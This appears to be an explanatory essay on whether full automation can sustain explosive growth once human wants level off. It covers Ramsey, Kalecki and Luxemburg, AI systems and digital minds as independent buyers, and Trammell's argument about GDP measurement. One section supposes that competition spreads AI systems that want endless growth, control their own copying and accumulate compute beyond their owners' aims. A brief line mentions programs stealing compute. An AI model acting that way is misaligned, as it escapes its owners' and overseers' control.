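An owner with a curvature of 14 wants her consumption to grow by 2 percent a year. She therefore consumes 93 percent of her income and lets her machines grow by 2 percent a year too, rather than 30 percent. If all owners were like her, the economy would grow slowly by choice, much as Vollrath imagined. People who save only in order to consume would never choose the path on which consumption shrinks to half a percent of output, because they would be building machines whose output they never meant to use.

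Satiation in this sense has to be strong to stop explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines keep getting more productive, no fixed curvature of utility is enough, however high. The interest rate keeps rising, so owners choose ever faster consumption growth. Growth stays moderate only if curvature rises quickly enough as people get richer.

Trammell's example of a person who tires of machine goods has this property, because her curvature rises in step with her consumption. If she starts with a curvature of 1 and always earns a 30 percent return, her consumption rises by the same amount each year. Its growth rate therefore falls from 28 percent a year at first to about 7 percent after ten years and about 4 percent after twenty. It is hard to know how quickly real people's curvature rises at incomes nobody has yet had.

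The return in the rule must also be measured in things people want to consume. Trammell told Patel that if one robot could make 100 robots in a year, the interest rate would be 10,000 percent in robots. But if each robot then traded for only a hundredth as many ballet performances, someone who wanted to see ballet would have gained nothing by waiting.

The Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey had already built a limit to wants into the theory of saving. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, called the highest rate of enjoyment that an economy could ever provide "Bliss". He thought it wrong to discount later enjoyment, and without impatience he reached a simple rule:

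saving × value of an extra pound = bliss − present enjoyment

Ramsey illustrated this by putting bliss at a family income of £5,000 a year and giving it a score of 8. A family with £500 should then save about £300 and live on £200, a standard of living that scores 3. At that level an extra pound is worth about a sixtieth of a point, so £300 is worth about 5 points, the gap between 3 and 8. He remarked that this was far more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

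People who expect to reach bliss may save heavily on the way there, but have no reason to save more once they arrive. At 30 percent growth, income would rise from £500 to £5,000 in about nine years. Greater patience wouldn't prolong the growth. In the last case Ramsey considered, families discount the future at different rates. The patient ones end up at bliss, the impatient ones fall to bare subsistence, and the capital stock stops growing. Ramsey allowed that inventions might raise the level of bliss, a reason to save more, but noted that they would also make income easier to earn later, a reason to save less.

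### Other reasons to build

Investment can therefore replace consumption only if enough owners want machines for some purpose other than their own later consumption. Several such purposes are plausible, and they differ in how much output they could absorb.

Davidson's point about defence also gives governments a reason to invest. Take two countries with economies of equal size, whose machines each make 80 percent of their own cost in a year. If one country invests half its output and the other a fifth, they grow by 30 and 6 percent a year. After ten years the first country's economy is nearly eight times as large as the second's, so it could buy nearly eight times as many weapons with the same share of output. The slower country has good reason to match its rival's investment, even if its citizens want nothing more for themselves. The race could continue for as long as both sides care about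 their relative strength, though a treaty they trusted or a victory by one side could stop it. A government that only wants to deter an attack might also decide that it has enough weapons.

Under Vollrath's exception for health, people who have enough of everything else still have a reason to build laboratories and computers for medical research. Suppose each tenfold rise in research spending added two years to life expectancy. At 30 percent annual growth, spending would rise tenfold about every nine years, and many people would gladly pay for two extra years. But Trammell and Korinek also discuss models in which the pace of research has a limit, however many researchers there are, perhaps because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Near that limit, more machines would add little, so people who wanted longer lives would have little reason to buy them.

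Saving for later generations is a weaker reason to invest than it seems, because if wants level off, parents who have enough need only leave each child enough too. The stock of machines then has to grow only as fast as the population. Ramsey thought the possible losses from war and earthquakes were the most serious thing he had left out, and they would be a reason to keep spare machines. A cautious family might want ten times as many machines as it needs, but at 30 percent annual growth it would have them within nine years.

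Some people may want to create and provide for new beings. Trammell described this motive to Patel from the standpoint of a classical utilitarian, who wants to maximize total happiness. Each new happy being adds to the total, however many already exist, so the value of more wealth does not have to level off. He traced the idea back at least to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who pointed out that the energy of the stars could power vast numbers of happy simulated minds. Few people hold this view firmly enough to spend their fortunes on it, but those who do could use almost any amount of output.

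The desire for power may also be insatiable, like Keynes's relative needs. Trammell suggested that people might accumulate wealth for political, philosophical or religious influence, and end up in an arms race over what society believes. This would support growth only if rivals competed with things that machines can make. Competing through persuasive AI systems would support growth because it would use a lot of computing, but bidding for a fixed number of newspapers would not.

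Other owners may simply like being rich. Patel pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg could have Meta pay him dividends and spend them, but would rather it built more data centres. Imas accepted that people who want wealth for its own sake would keep investing, but doubted that there are many of them. He thinks rich people mostly want admiration and eventually spend their money to get it. Patel replied that the great industrialists gave their fortunes away because they were going to die. Trammell added that some people have always loved accumulating wealth, but their heirs squandered it or their foundations spent it. Much longer lives would remove one reason that fortunes get spent.

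But wanting wealth isn't quite the same as wanting machines. If the price of machines falls as fast as their number grows, an owner who wants to maximize net worth gains nothing by building more of them and might prefer to bid for land. An owner who wants to run the largest industrial empire in the solar system would keep building.

Settling space would take that many machines. Patel mentioned that Elon Musk, the richest person in the world, already talks about mass drivers on the moon, which are electromagnetic launchers for cargo. His extreme case was a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that would travel to another star and build copies of itself there, so each settled system would help settle others. Whether or not it is practical, settling space is an unusually strong motive to invest, because the machines do what the owner wants without anybody having to buy what they make. A few owners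 with such a motive would be enough if they reinvested so much that they came to own most of the world's machines.

### Tugan-Baranovsky and Luxemburg

Ramsey's theory assumes that somebody always puts people's savings to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* notes that he simplified the problem by assuming full employment of capital and labour. Readers of Karl Marx had long disputed whether private firms would invest all that people saved.

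Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, thought production creates its own market. In a passage Luxemburg quotes, he argued that if planners had full information and could move labour and capital freely, supply would not exceed demand "however low the level of social consumption". Firms could sell machines to other firms, which would use them to make more machines. Gluts would happen only when industries grew out of proportion to one another.

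Rosa Luxemburg, the Polish-German revolutionary, denied that investment could replace consumption. She complained that more coal served to make more iron, more iron to make more machines, and more machines to dig more coal, with more food for the growing number of workers who did all this. "We are running in circles," she wrote. She argued that capitalists would have no reason to expand unless buyers outside the system, such as peasants or people in countries that capitalism had not yet reached, bought the surplus. Once capitalism had absorbed these buyers, its growth would end. Bukharin (1925) replied in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital* that expansion itself raises the limits of consumption, because it increases capitalists' income, employs more workers and adds to the stock of means of production.

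The Polish economist Michał Kalecki assessed both arguments in *The Problem of Effective Demand with Tugan-Baranovski and Rosa Luxemburg* (1967, reprinted as Kalecki 1971). He agreed with Tugan-Baranovsky that firms can sell everything at any level of consumption if investment is large enough. He also thought it made sense for capitalists to make coal and steel in order to make more coal and steel, since they produce for profit and not to meet people's needs. But Kalecki objected that Tugan-Baranovsky had shown only that investment could be large enough, and had assumed that it was without explaining why capitalists would keep investing that much.

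Kalecki gave an example in which the stock of equipment grows by 4 percent a year and another 3 percent of it wears out, so firms invest 7 percent of the stock each year. They keep doing so because it has worked so far. If they then decide to invest only 6 percent, investment falls by about 14 percent. The firms that make equipment lay off workers, who buy less, and capitalists' own consumption falls along with profits, until total output is about 14 percent below what the equipment could make. Seeing this, capitalists no longer want to invest even 6 percent. The economy might recover, but Kalecki saw no reason why it should return to 4 percent growth, and it might settle at no growth.

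Kalecki thought Luxemburg was right to be sceptical but had her reasons wrong. She wrote as if capitalists decided on investment together, when they "certainly do not invest as a class". She also counted all sales to outsiders as extra demand, although only the excess of exports over imports adds to it. He thought growth didn't strictly need outside markets, because new technology could also keep it going. Firms that invest today expect an advantage over firms that invested yesterday, so they build even when sales are flat. But he added that this might not be enough to keep all the equipment busy. *Rosa Luxemburg and Michał Kalecki* (2022), a book chapter, reads Luxemburg as more worried about too little investment than about too little consumption, which would bring her closer to Kalecki.

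### What full automation changes

Full automation makes Tugan-Baranovsky's circle easier to sustain. In his day, each round of expansion needed more workers, who needed more food. Machines that build machines need neither, so production could keep expanding without any rise in consumption. Automation also weakens Bukharin's reply, because the extra workers would be machines with no wages to spend.

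This argument doesn't answer Kalecki's question about why firms would invest, and faster growth makes the question more serious. If the stock of machines grows by 30 percent a year and a tenth wears out each year, annual investment is 40 percent of the stock. Suppose owners then lose confidence and plan for only 4 percent growth. Investment falls to 14 percent of the stock, a drop of 65 percent, and by Kalecki's reasoning output falls to about 65 percent below what the machines could make. An economy that makes mostly machines would have little other demand to sustain output.

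New technology might steady such an economy, as Kalecki thought it did in his own time, because AI research would give firms that invested promptly an advantage over their rivals. But fast progress also gives firms a reason to wait for next year's cheaper and better machines.

Kalecki thought arms orders had come to play a leading part in keeping American capitalism going. He argued that they add to demand only if the government pays for them by borrowing or by taxing profits, because a tax on workers cuts what workers buy. After full automation nearly all income would be profit, so a tax on owners would mostly take money they might otherwise leave idle. The government could spend it on weapons, research or anything else its voters or rulers wanted.

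Whether investment can replace consumption also depends on who owns the machines. Kalecki remarked that if capitalists invested as a class, they might do what Tugan-Baranovsky prescribed. Thousands of competing firms can't easily invest as a class, since each has to guess whether the others will keep buying. A government that owned most of the machines could do it, and so could a few very rich owners who ordered machines from their own factories for their own purposes.

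## The case that AI systems will become buyers

If AI systems earned money, kept it, and spent it on compute (the computing capacity they run on) for their own purposes, producers could keep expanding by selling to them after people had all they wanted. Erdil and Besiroglu allowed for this when they wrote that AI workers don't add to the number of consumers unless their own consumption counts.

People often call any purchase that an AI system is involved in "AI demand." Most such purchases add little to what people and firms would have bought anyway, so it matters whose money the system spends and whose aims it serves.

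### Whose money the AI spends

A shopping agent spends a person's money on things they want. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on markets with AI agents, treats the use of such agents as "derived demand", because people adopt them to get good decisions with less effort. If an agent books its user a $400 flight and she pays $20 for the agent, national accountants record $420 of household consumption. The agent may raise her spending by finding things she would never have looked for, or lower it by finding better prices. Her income and wants still limit what she buys, and the flight still takes up her time.

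A purchasing agent spends a firm's money. When a bakery's AI orders flour, it is buying an input, which isn't final demand. An oven that will last ten years counts as final demand because it is investment, but it would count equally if the baker had ordered it. The bakery wants the oven in order to sell bread, so the agent gives it no new reason to buy one.

An independent AI buyer would have its own income and spend it on its own aims. Manzotti (2022), in *I Shop Therefore I Am*, asked whether such an "artificial consumer" is conceivable and whether it could help to raise GDP. Only AI buyers of this kind would add a new source of final demand.

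The cost of running AI systems is not a separate kind of demand either. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) gives examples of how making and using AI software already enters GDP. New Space Economy's *Measuring AI in the U.S. Economy* (2026) lists the existing categories, including software, research, chips and inputs. The category depends on who spends the money and how long the purchase lasts.

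| Spending | How accountants record it |
|---|---|
| A person's subscription to an AI service | Household consumption |
| A firm's fee for AI services it uses up within the year | Input, already in the price of what the firm sells |
| Electricity for an AI company's data centre | Input |
| Chips and buildings for the data centre | Investment |
| A model that its developer will use for years | Investment, as software |
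| A government office's fee for an AI service | Government purchases |

The table has no row for an AI system that pays its own bills, because accountants don't recognise such a party. A United Nations draft chapter of the 2025 rules for national accounts defines an institutional unit as an entity that can own assets, take on debts and deal with others in its own right. An older European definition, in *The Institutional Units*, also requires a unit to be able to make contracts and be legally responsible for its decisions. AI systems don't meet these tests. According to Strassner's *AI, Data and the Update of the System of National Accounts*, the updated international rules list AI under computer software, which makes it an asset that somebody else owns.

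Suppose an AI system uses $6,000 of compute to write software that households buy for $10,000. If a company owns the system, final demand is $10,000, since the price of the software already covers the compute. Now suppose the law frees the system and accountants class it as a household. It earns $10,000 and spends $6,000 on the compute that keeps it running, much as a worker buys food. Final demand rises to $16,000, although no more has been produced. Similarly, if a slave plantation began to pay wages, the workers' food would change in the accounts from an input, like horse feed, to consumption.

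If accountants classed the freed system as a corporation instead, GDP would stay at $10,000, because under their rules corporations buy inputs and invest but never consume. Either way, reclassifying the system can change the level of GDP at most once. AI buyers support growth only if they keep ordering things that nobody else would have ordered.

### What AI agents buy today

Payment companies have built ways for software to pay, mostly for shopping agents. Visa and Mastercard announced services for AI agents in April 2025, and in September 2025 OpenAI began letting American users buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. In these cases the money is the cardholder's. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, launched x402 in 2025, a system that lets a program pay small sums for data or compute as it works. A firm whose software pays this way is buying inputs.

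Anthropic tested its Claude model as a purchasing agent in *Project Vend* (2025) by having it run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose and ordered the stock and set the prices. It lost money, partly because it sold metal cubes for less than they had cost. Anthropic had set the goal of making a profit, and the snacks and cubes became part of final demand only when people bought them.

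Official statistics don't show how much AI agents buy. According to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, the American national accounts have no line that identifies AI.

The economist Anton Korinek defines artificial agents more broadly. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, a Darden School of Business profile of his work, he calls tech firms such as Google and Facebook the most tangible examples today. They spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018, and he estimated that the economy of artificial agents had grown at double-digit rates for a decade while the human economy had almost stagnated. But those firms bought servers to earn money from human customers, so their spending doesn't show that machines have become a separate source of demand.

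### How digital minds could add demand

Korinek also offers the clearest framework for a future in which they do. In ordinary economics, people consume and machines are objects that people invest in. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, describes both as "entities" that supply work and absorb output in order to maintain, improve or multiply themselves. The total that machines absorb is then:

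output that machines absorb = output each machine uses × number of machines

Nobody in this economy has to consume more than before. If the number of machines grows by 30 percent a year and each uses a fixed amount of compute, total compute use also grows by 30 percent a year.

The same arithmetic applies to digital minds, meaning software systems that have wants or welfare of their own, or that people treat as if they did. In the next table, digital minds start with 2 percent of all spending. Their number grows by 30 percent a year while spending per mind stays constant, and human spending grows by 2 percent a year.

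| Years | Human spending | Digital minds' spending | Their share | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98 | 2 | 2% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 119 | 28 | 19% | 7% |
| 20 | 146 | 380 | 72% | 22% |
| 30 | 178 | 5,240 | 97% | 29% |

Limits on human wants matter during the first ten years, when people still do more than 80 percent of the spending and total growth stays below 8 percent a year, but they barely matter after twenty. Digital minds would have to start with a larger share of spending, or multiply faster, to cause explosive growth within a decade.

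Some AI researchers support this picture by comparing it with human population growth. More people means more customers, even though each person eats only a few meals a day, and the researchers ask why AI systems should be different. These systems needn't want films or cars. Jeff Bezos spends heavily on rockets rather than films, and the economy doesn't suffer as a result. An AI system with money and an ambition to cure cancer would buy laboratories and chips. It could also copy itself far faster than people can raise children.

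The comparison works only if the newcomers have money to spend. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines an economy of software copies of human brains. Copying is so cheap that competition pushes the copies' wages down close to the cost of running them. Workers that poor would spend nearly all they earned, unlike the owners in Imas's model, whose savings sit unspent, but they couldn't pay for much growth.

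Suppose a digital mind earns $10,000 a year, spends $5,500 on power and repairs, and wants to make copies of itself. Hardware for one copy costs $15,000, so the $4,500 left over pays for 30 percent of a copy. If every mind did this, their numbers and their spending would grow by 30 percent a year. If competition cut their earnings to $7,000, each could afford only 10 percent of a copy, and growth would fall to 10 percent. If earnings fell to $5,500, growth would stop unless somebody else paid for the hardware.

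The researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that some digital minds could get far more well-being out of the same resources than people can, partly because they could run faster. A mind that runs ten times faster fits ten days of experience into one day, using roughly ten times as much compute. A digital mind could therefore have more than 24 hours a day in which to consume, unlike a person.

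But a mind that gains a lot from each dollar won't necessarily spend much, because it might be happy on very little and want no more. Its demand depends on how slowly the value of further dollars falls, and on whether it has any dollars. The argument gives more reason to expect demand from digital minds if rich people accept it and give them money, as Trammell's utilitarian would.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman estimated how many digital minds the Earth could support. Capturing 5 or 10 percent of the sunlight that reaches the planet would provide about a million watts per person. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so equally efficient computers could run 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI for each person. Starting from one per person, the population of digital minds could grow by 30 percent a year for about 41 years before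 reaching that number.

Spending by AI minds might not keep up with their numbers. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running a mind on 20 watts costs about $18 a year. If there were fifty thousand minds for each human and they bought only electricity, they would spend about $880,000 a year per human, about 65 times today's world output of roughly $13,500 per person. That would cover about 16 years of growth at 30 percent a year. To sustain growth for longer, the minds would have to buy other things too, most obviously hardware.

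### Whether an AI system has to want anything

*The Agent Economy* (2026) contains the common objection that machines have no drive of their own for survival or prosperity and that people have to set their goals. If so, it seems odd to call them consumers.

Korinek argues that an entity doesn't need to be conscious to absorb resources. His framework needs only a description of how the entity behaves, which takes the place of a human consumer's preferences. A charitable foundation, for example, feels nothing, and the founder who set its goals may have died a century ago, yet it owns money and spends it every year. Its orders create work for builders and suppliers just as anyone else's do. Similarly, an AI system with a fortune and instructions to map every star in the galaxy would be a very large customer, whether or not it cared about stars.

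Corporations are a less helpful precedent. Kuipers (2012) argued in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* that corporations are already artificial agents that act in the economy on their own behalf. But a corporation normally has to earn a return for its shareholders. If every large listed company announced that it would spend all its money on rockets with no prospect of profit, share prices would crash and lenders would stop lending. An AI system running a listed company would face the same pressure, so its purchases would still depend on finding customers.

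An AI system that only pursues its owner's goals therefore adds no demand beyond the owner's. If the system's income legally belongs to someone who wants nothing more, that person can leave the money in the bank however many projects the system proposes. AI systems would add demand only if owners gave them money outright, as founders do with foundations, or if the law let the systems keep what they earn.

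### What the law allows

No major legal system lets an AI system hold property in its own name, and some American lawmakers want to keep it that way. Idaho barred legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient and forbid them to own property. In 2017, however, the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", mainly so that they could be liable for damage they caused.

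In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued that AI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Their reason was safety, because an AI system that can gain from peaceful trade has less reason to fight people. If legislators adopted the proposal, it would also create independent AI buyers.

AI systems could also get some control of money without new rights. The human directors of a company or trust could agree to do whatever an AI system advises. Legally, it would still be an ordinary company or trust, so the arrangement would last only as long as the directors cooperated. Korinek adds that machines might take resources outside the market, as computer viruses do. A program that steals compute uses up output but doesn't pay the producer, so it doesn't add to the demand that firms need to sell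 their goods.

Ownership would raise further problems. In a survey of AI agents in the economy, Hadfield and Koh (2025) treat the institutions such markets would need as a largely open question. One difficulty is deciding how many owners there are. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, points out that AI systems can copy, merge and split, so economists can no longer assume a fixed list of parties. If a government paid every digital mind $10,000 a year, a mind that made a thousand copies of itself overnight could claim another $10 million a year. A sensible government would cap the payments or fix them per group of copies, so the minds' income would no longer grow with their number.

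Perrier also gives each party a weight between zero and one, according to how much institutions count its welfare, and takes no position on what weight AI systems deserve. He thinks AI systems may not have one stable set of wants to count. A system might make opposite choices in different contexts, or rewrite its own preferences. These problems make it hard to say whether an AI buyer is better off, but they matter less to a firm that sells chips, which only needs the buyer to pay.

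### Whether growth-seeking agents will spread

Competition could produce AI systems that want endless growth even if nobody designs them to. Patel made this argument to Imas and Trammell. Evolution gave people their drives because creatures with those drives survived, and human wants now determine what the world economy makes. He expects a similar process among AI systems and the firms that use them. Those that grow will become more common, and they probably won't be the ones that prefer to buy services from humans, such as baristas. They will save more and have an insatiable demand for some resource, such as compute.

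Shulman gives a reason why this would happen among firms. He expects companies run entirely by AI systems to be faster and cheaper than those that wait for human decisions, and to drive them out of business. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) simply assumes that firms tend to maximise growth. In the extreme case, it foresees people becoming "extremely addicted to consumption and to work". On that view, growth-seeking firms would try to increase human wants as well as machine ones.

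Selection for growth-seeking agents can start from a small base. Suppose such agents own 1 percent of the world's machines and reinvest everything, so that their machines multiply by 30 percent a year while the rest grow by 5 percent. They would own 42 percent of all machines after 20 years and 68 percent after 25. Over those 25 years, annual world growth would rise from a little over 5 percent to about 22 percent. The same mechanism operates among human savers, except that an AI system has no heirs who might spend what it has accumulated.

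This calculation assumes that the growth-seekers keep earning 30 percent. Imas's point about returns applies here too, since an agent's profits will fall if it accumulates machines nobody has a use for. Agents that want compute for its own sake would keep accumulating it, but only as long as they could pay for it. The calculation also assumes that the growth-seekers keep what they earn, which means that shareholders don't demand dividends and governments don't tax the fortune away or break it up. People who lose a contest for resources often change the rules, and they would have 20 years to do so.

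Selection also doesn't have to favour AI systems that seek growth. At present, developers decide which models to copy, and they copy the ones that customers will pay for. A model that spent its time on its own projects would lose customers to one that did as it was told. As long as people decide which models to copy, competition should spread obedient systems, which add no demand beyond that of their owners. Patel's argument becomes stronger if AI systems come to control their own copying, or if the firms that choose them are run by AI.

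### Where the machines' money would go

Patel also noted that the money people spend on machine-made goods might not come back to them. A person who runs a café buys things from the automated economy, but the automated economy has no use for coffee made by a human. Imas agreed, saying he saw no reason why a fully autonomous AI with its own welfare would prefer to deal with people. AI buyers could therefore keep factories busy without restoring anyone's wages.

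*Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) models trade among people and AI agents and reaches a stark version of this conclusion. In any equilibrium, agents that are more powerful than the rest bring no economic benefit to the weaker ones. People could still earn money from AI buyers for as long as they owned things those buyers needed, such as land, power stations and chip factories.

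In Korinek's model, the effect on people depends on how productive the machines are. Each additional machine competes with people for output if machines produce little, but machines that produce more than they use can support a larger human population as well. The danger comes from things nobody can make more of, such as land. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* responds to Bostrom's claim that even a minute share of an astronomically large GDP would be a fortune by arguing that this fails if food stays scarce and its price climbs. If digital minds wanted the same fields for solar panels that people wanted for wheat, a person's income might rise a hundredfold measured in compute and still buy less bread.

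## The case that output can explode while measured GDP does not

Investment and AI buyers could keep purchases growing after people have enough of today's goods. Philip Trammell answers the demand objection differently. He thinks the objectors could be right that GDP growth will stay modest but wrong about how much machines will produce. People might tire of one good after another, as the objectors expect, while machines make vastly more of everything.

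Trammell published a first version of this argument in 2025 and the full one, *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, in August 2026. In the 2026 paper, he asks readers to imagine a phone call from 2046 that reveals which of two possible futures has happened. He thinks they should often hope for the one in which GDP grew more slowly.

### Why the order of events matters

Because a good's weight in real GDP growth changes with its share of spending, the total can depend on the order in which goods became plentiful. Suppose a person's well-being follows this formula:

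well-being = ln(food) + songs

Another song is always worth the same to her, but each unit of food is worth less the more she has. If a song costs $1, she spends $1 in total on food, however much food there is. Food is half of her spending when she has one song and an eleventh when she has ten. Now suppose both goods become ten times as plentiful, one after the other.

| Order | Real GDP after the first rise | Real GDP after both |
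|---|---|---|
| Food first, then songs | 3.2× | 17× |
| Songs first, then food | 5.5× | 6.8× |

Her starting and final goods and relative prices are the same in both rows, but real GDP grows two and a half times as much in the first. This is because food made up half of spending while the quantity of food was growing in the first row, and only an eleventh in the second.

This can't happen if everyone has the same homothetic preferences. If she always split her budget equally between food and songs, real GDP would rise tenfold in either order. In general, homothetic preferences allow economists to score well-being so that doubling every quantity doubles the score. Buyers choose goods so that prices match what one more unit of each is worth to them. A good's spending share is then its quantity times the value of one more unit, divided by the score, so:

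sum of (spending share × growth in quantity) = growth of the score

The score depends only on what people have now, so the route they took doesn't matter.

When people have different tastes, real GDP growth can also depend on the order in which outputs rise. Suppose one group buys only wine and another only books, and the wine drinkers receive 90 percent of income this year but only 10 percent next year. If wine output rises by 50 percent this year and book output by 50 percent next year, real GDP grows by 45 percent each year and more than doubles. If the increases come in the opposite order, it grows by only 5 percent each year.

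In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell imagined an American economy identical to the real one in 1950 and 2025, but in which the iPhone came out in 1971 and the microwave in 2006. He said that unless preferences are homothetic, identical and unchanging, some history like this would produce any given growth figure, even with perfect measurement. He concluded that real GDP "is not a quantity". His interviewer, Anson Ho, objected to the wording, because physicists call work a quantity although it depends on the path taken. But he agreed that two economies can make exactly the same things in both years and still have different measured growth.

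Trammell considers the familiar complaints about GDP, such as its omission of free software and home cooking, less serious. Statisticians could in principle fix them, for example by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a free product. But those amounts would still go into an index whose value depends on the order of events.

### Food and string quartets

Trammell's main example has two goods. The supply of food grows by 5 percent a year. At some point somebody invents the string quartet, and once performances are common, their number grows by 1 percent a year. Each good can add only so much to well-being. A simple formula with this property is:

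well-being = food ÷ (1 + food) + quartets ÷ (1 + quartets)

Suppose each person has one unit of food when someone invents the quartet, and performances quickly rise to one per person. The table compares this world with one in which nobody invents the quartet. Real GDP just before the invention is 1.

| Years later | Growth with quartets | Real GDP with quartets | Real GDP without | Well-being with quartets | Well-being without |
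|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 12 | 11 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.1% | 26 | 131 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

People have the same amount of food in both worlds and are better off with quartets throughout. But food becomes so plentiful that spending moves to music, and growth falls towards 1 percent. Without quartets there is nothing else to buy, so food keeps all of the spending and growth stays at 5 percent forever. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, show the same pattern in an economy where farms and quartets compete for workers. (This Jones is Charles Jones of Stanford, not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report.)

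If quartets gradually disappeared after the hundredth year, people would have the same food as in a world that never had quartets. But real GDP would fall by more than 99 percent and end up over a thousand times lower than in that world.

### More goods, slower growth

Trammell extends the example to a long list of possible goods. Food grows by 5 percent a year, quartets by 5/2 percent, haircuts by 5/3 percent, and so on, with each new good growing more slowly than the ones before. In the long run the slowest good takes nearly all of the spending. If people invent n goods:

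long-run growth = 5 ÷ n percent a year

With five goods, growth settles at 1 percent. Each further invention makes people better off but lowers GDP, so people are better off in the possible futures where GDP is lower.

People living in that world would still find GDP a useful measure. Countries with a higher GDP could afford more of whatever goods existed. GDP and living standards would both fall in years with a bad harvest and rise over the centuries. Trammell thinks these patterns explain why economists trust GDP. But the patterns come from comparing places and dates within a single history, and they don't show which of two possible futures is better.

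He concedes that the list may look rigged, since computer chips are newer than concerts and improve much faster. He gives two reasons why a wider range of goods could still slow growth. First, researchers have to divide their time among more products, so if a fixed number of them can raise productivity by 5 percent a year in one good, they can raise it by only 5/n percent in each of n goods. Second, new goods are expensive at first, so firms make few of them and gain little practice.

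Full automation would multiply the number of researchers, which weakens the first reason unless the number of goods grows even faster. If machines did 100 times as much research on 300 times as many goods, each good would get a third as much research as before, and by the same arithmetic its productivity growth would also fall to a third. Nobody knows whether machines would spread their research that thinly. Trammell says only that they could, and that people might prefer the result.

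### Goods that become free

In both of those examples some goods stay scarce. In a third, machines eventually make an unlimited amount of every good, and measured growth still never rises. People can make only tiny amounts of each good at first, but its output grows faster and faster until, on some date, it becomes free. Another good becomes free at every moment. Well-being from each good again has a ceiling, so people take all they want of the free goods and spend their money on those that are not yet free.

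In Trammell's units, a period is the time a good takes to go from its first sale to being free. Growth is a constant 400 percent per period, or 4 percent a year if a period is a century.

| Time until the good is free | Share of spending | Growth in quantity | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already free | 0% | unlimited supply | 0 points |
| 0–25 years | 24% | 4.2% | 1 point |
| 25–50 years | 36% | 2.8% | 1 point |
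| 50–75 years | 29% | 3.5% | 1 point |
| 75–100 years | 11% | 8.8% | 1 point |

The percentages in each row stay the same as the goods change over time. By the time a good's supply explodes, its share of spending is zero. Trammell compares this with books. Anyone can open unlimited free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales*, so people spend money on new books instead.

Horii (2024), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, has a related model in which a constant number of new goods arrives each year. In that model, measured GDP can keep growing at a positive rate without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of goods. So steady GDP growth is compatible with an underlying economy that is exploding or with one that adds new goods at a constant pace.

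All these examples depend on people having enough of each good, which is the demand objection in its good-by-good form.

### Whether this is the familiar drag from slow sectors

The 2025 version of the argument included full automation. Well-being follows the food-and-songs formula above, and people start with one good, whose supply grows by 2 percent a year. Automation raises productivity growth to 30 percent and makes a second good possible. All the extra capacity goes into the new good until people have 66 units of it for every unit of the old one. Machines then double the supply of the old good every year but stop improving at making the new one. The old good takes 1/67 of spending, so GDP grows by 100 ÷ 67, or about 1.5 percent a year, compared with 2 percent before automation. Without the new good, GDP would have grown by 100 percent a year.

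In the replies, one reader objected that this slowdown is the ordinary drag from slow-growing sectors, as in Vollrath's two-good economy. The reader rebuilt the example with both goods available from the start and no automation, and growth slowed in the same way. If people's tastes cause the slowdown, its arrival alongside AI would be a coincidence, and the past should be a reasonable guide to the effects of faster productivity growth.

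Trammell agreed that the arithmetic is the same, but in his version machines can do every task, and the slow good is one that they invented and cannot yet make quickly. People who expect this drag to limit AI usually point instead to something only humans can make, such as handicrafts. A believer in full automation can answer that no such task would remain or that buyers would accept a substitute. Trammell added that it need not be a coincidence if the new good arrives alongside full automation, because the same technology may make both possible.

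The reader then asked which goods would be impossible to make without full automation, even given unlimited time, and could think only of contrived examples. Trammell suggested to Epoch AI that one might be a very advanced product, perhaps built from tiny robots, that takes many steps in sequence to make. More machines would not help much if each step had to wait for the one before. This is plausible but speculative. Trammell wrote in 2025 that he would be surprised if the effect of new goods alone outweighed the general speed-up.

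In the example, the economy also grows explosively for about fifteen years before growth collapses, since that is how long output takes to rise from one unit to 67 at 30 percent a year. The example also assumes that people consume everything they produce. If owners put a steady share of their income into a fast-growing stock of machines, as in the economy that Trammell and Korinek describe, real GDP would keep growing quickly. So the argument is much weaker for an economy that reinvests most of its output than for one that mostly serves consumers.

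### One researcher's odds

Trammell thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that a good in fixed supply will hold GDP back permanently before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural resources used in production and some aspects of government, as well as the beaches, artefacts and human performers he has discussed elsewhere. He notes that most of these limits matter only because people want the scarce thing. A ban on renting beaches or hiring people would make real GDP explode again, just as a ban on quartets would, but it would leave people worse off.

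If machines do automate everything, his central guess is that GDP growth would be a million to ten million times today's rate. The figure comes from octopuses, some of which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year given enough food and space. Trammell sees no reason why robots built by a specialised supply chain should be slower at copying themselves. But he also allows a one-in-four chance that growth would peak at no more than ten times today's rate, partly because of new goods and partly because regulation and slow adoption could hold things up for decades. Together:

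chance that growth peaks at ten times today's rate or less = 1/3 + (1/4 × 2/3) = 1/2

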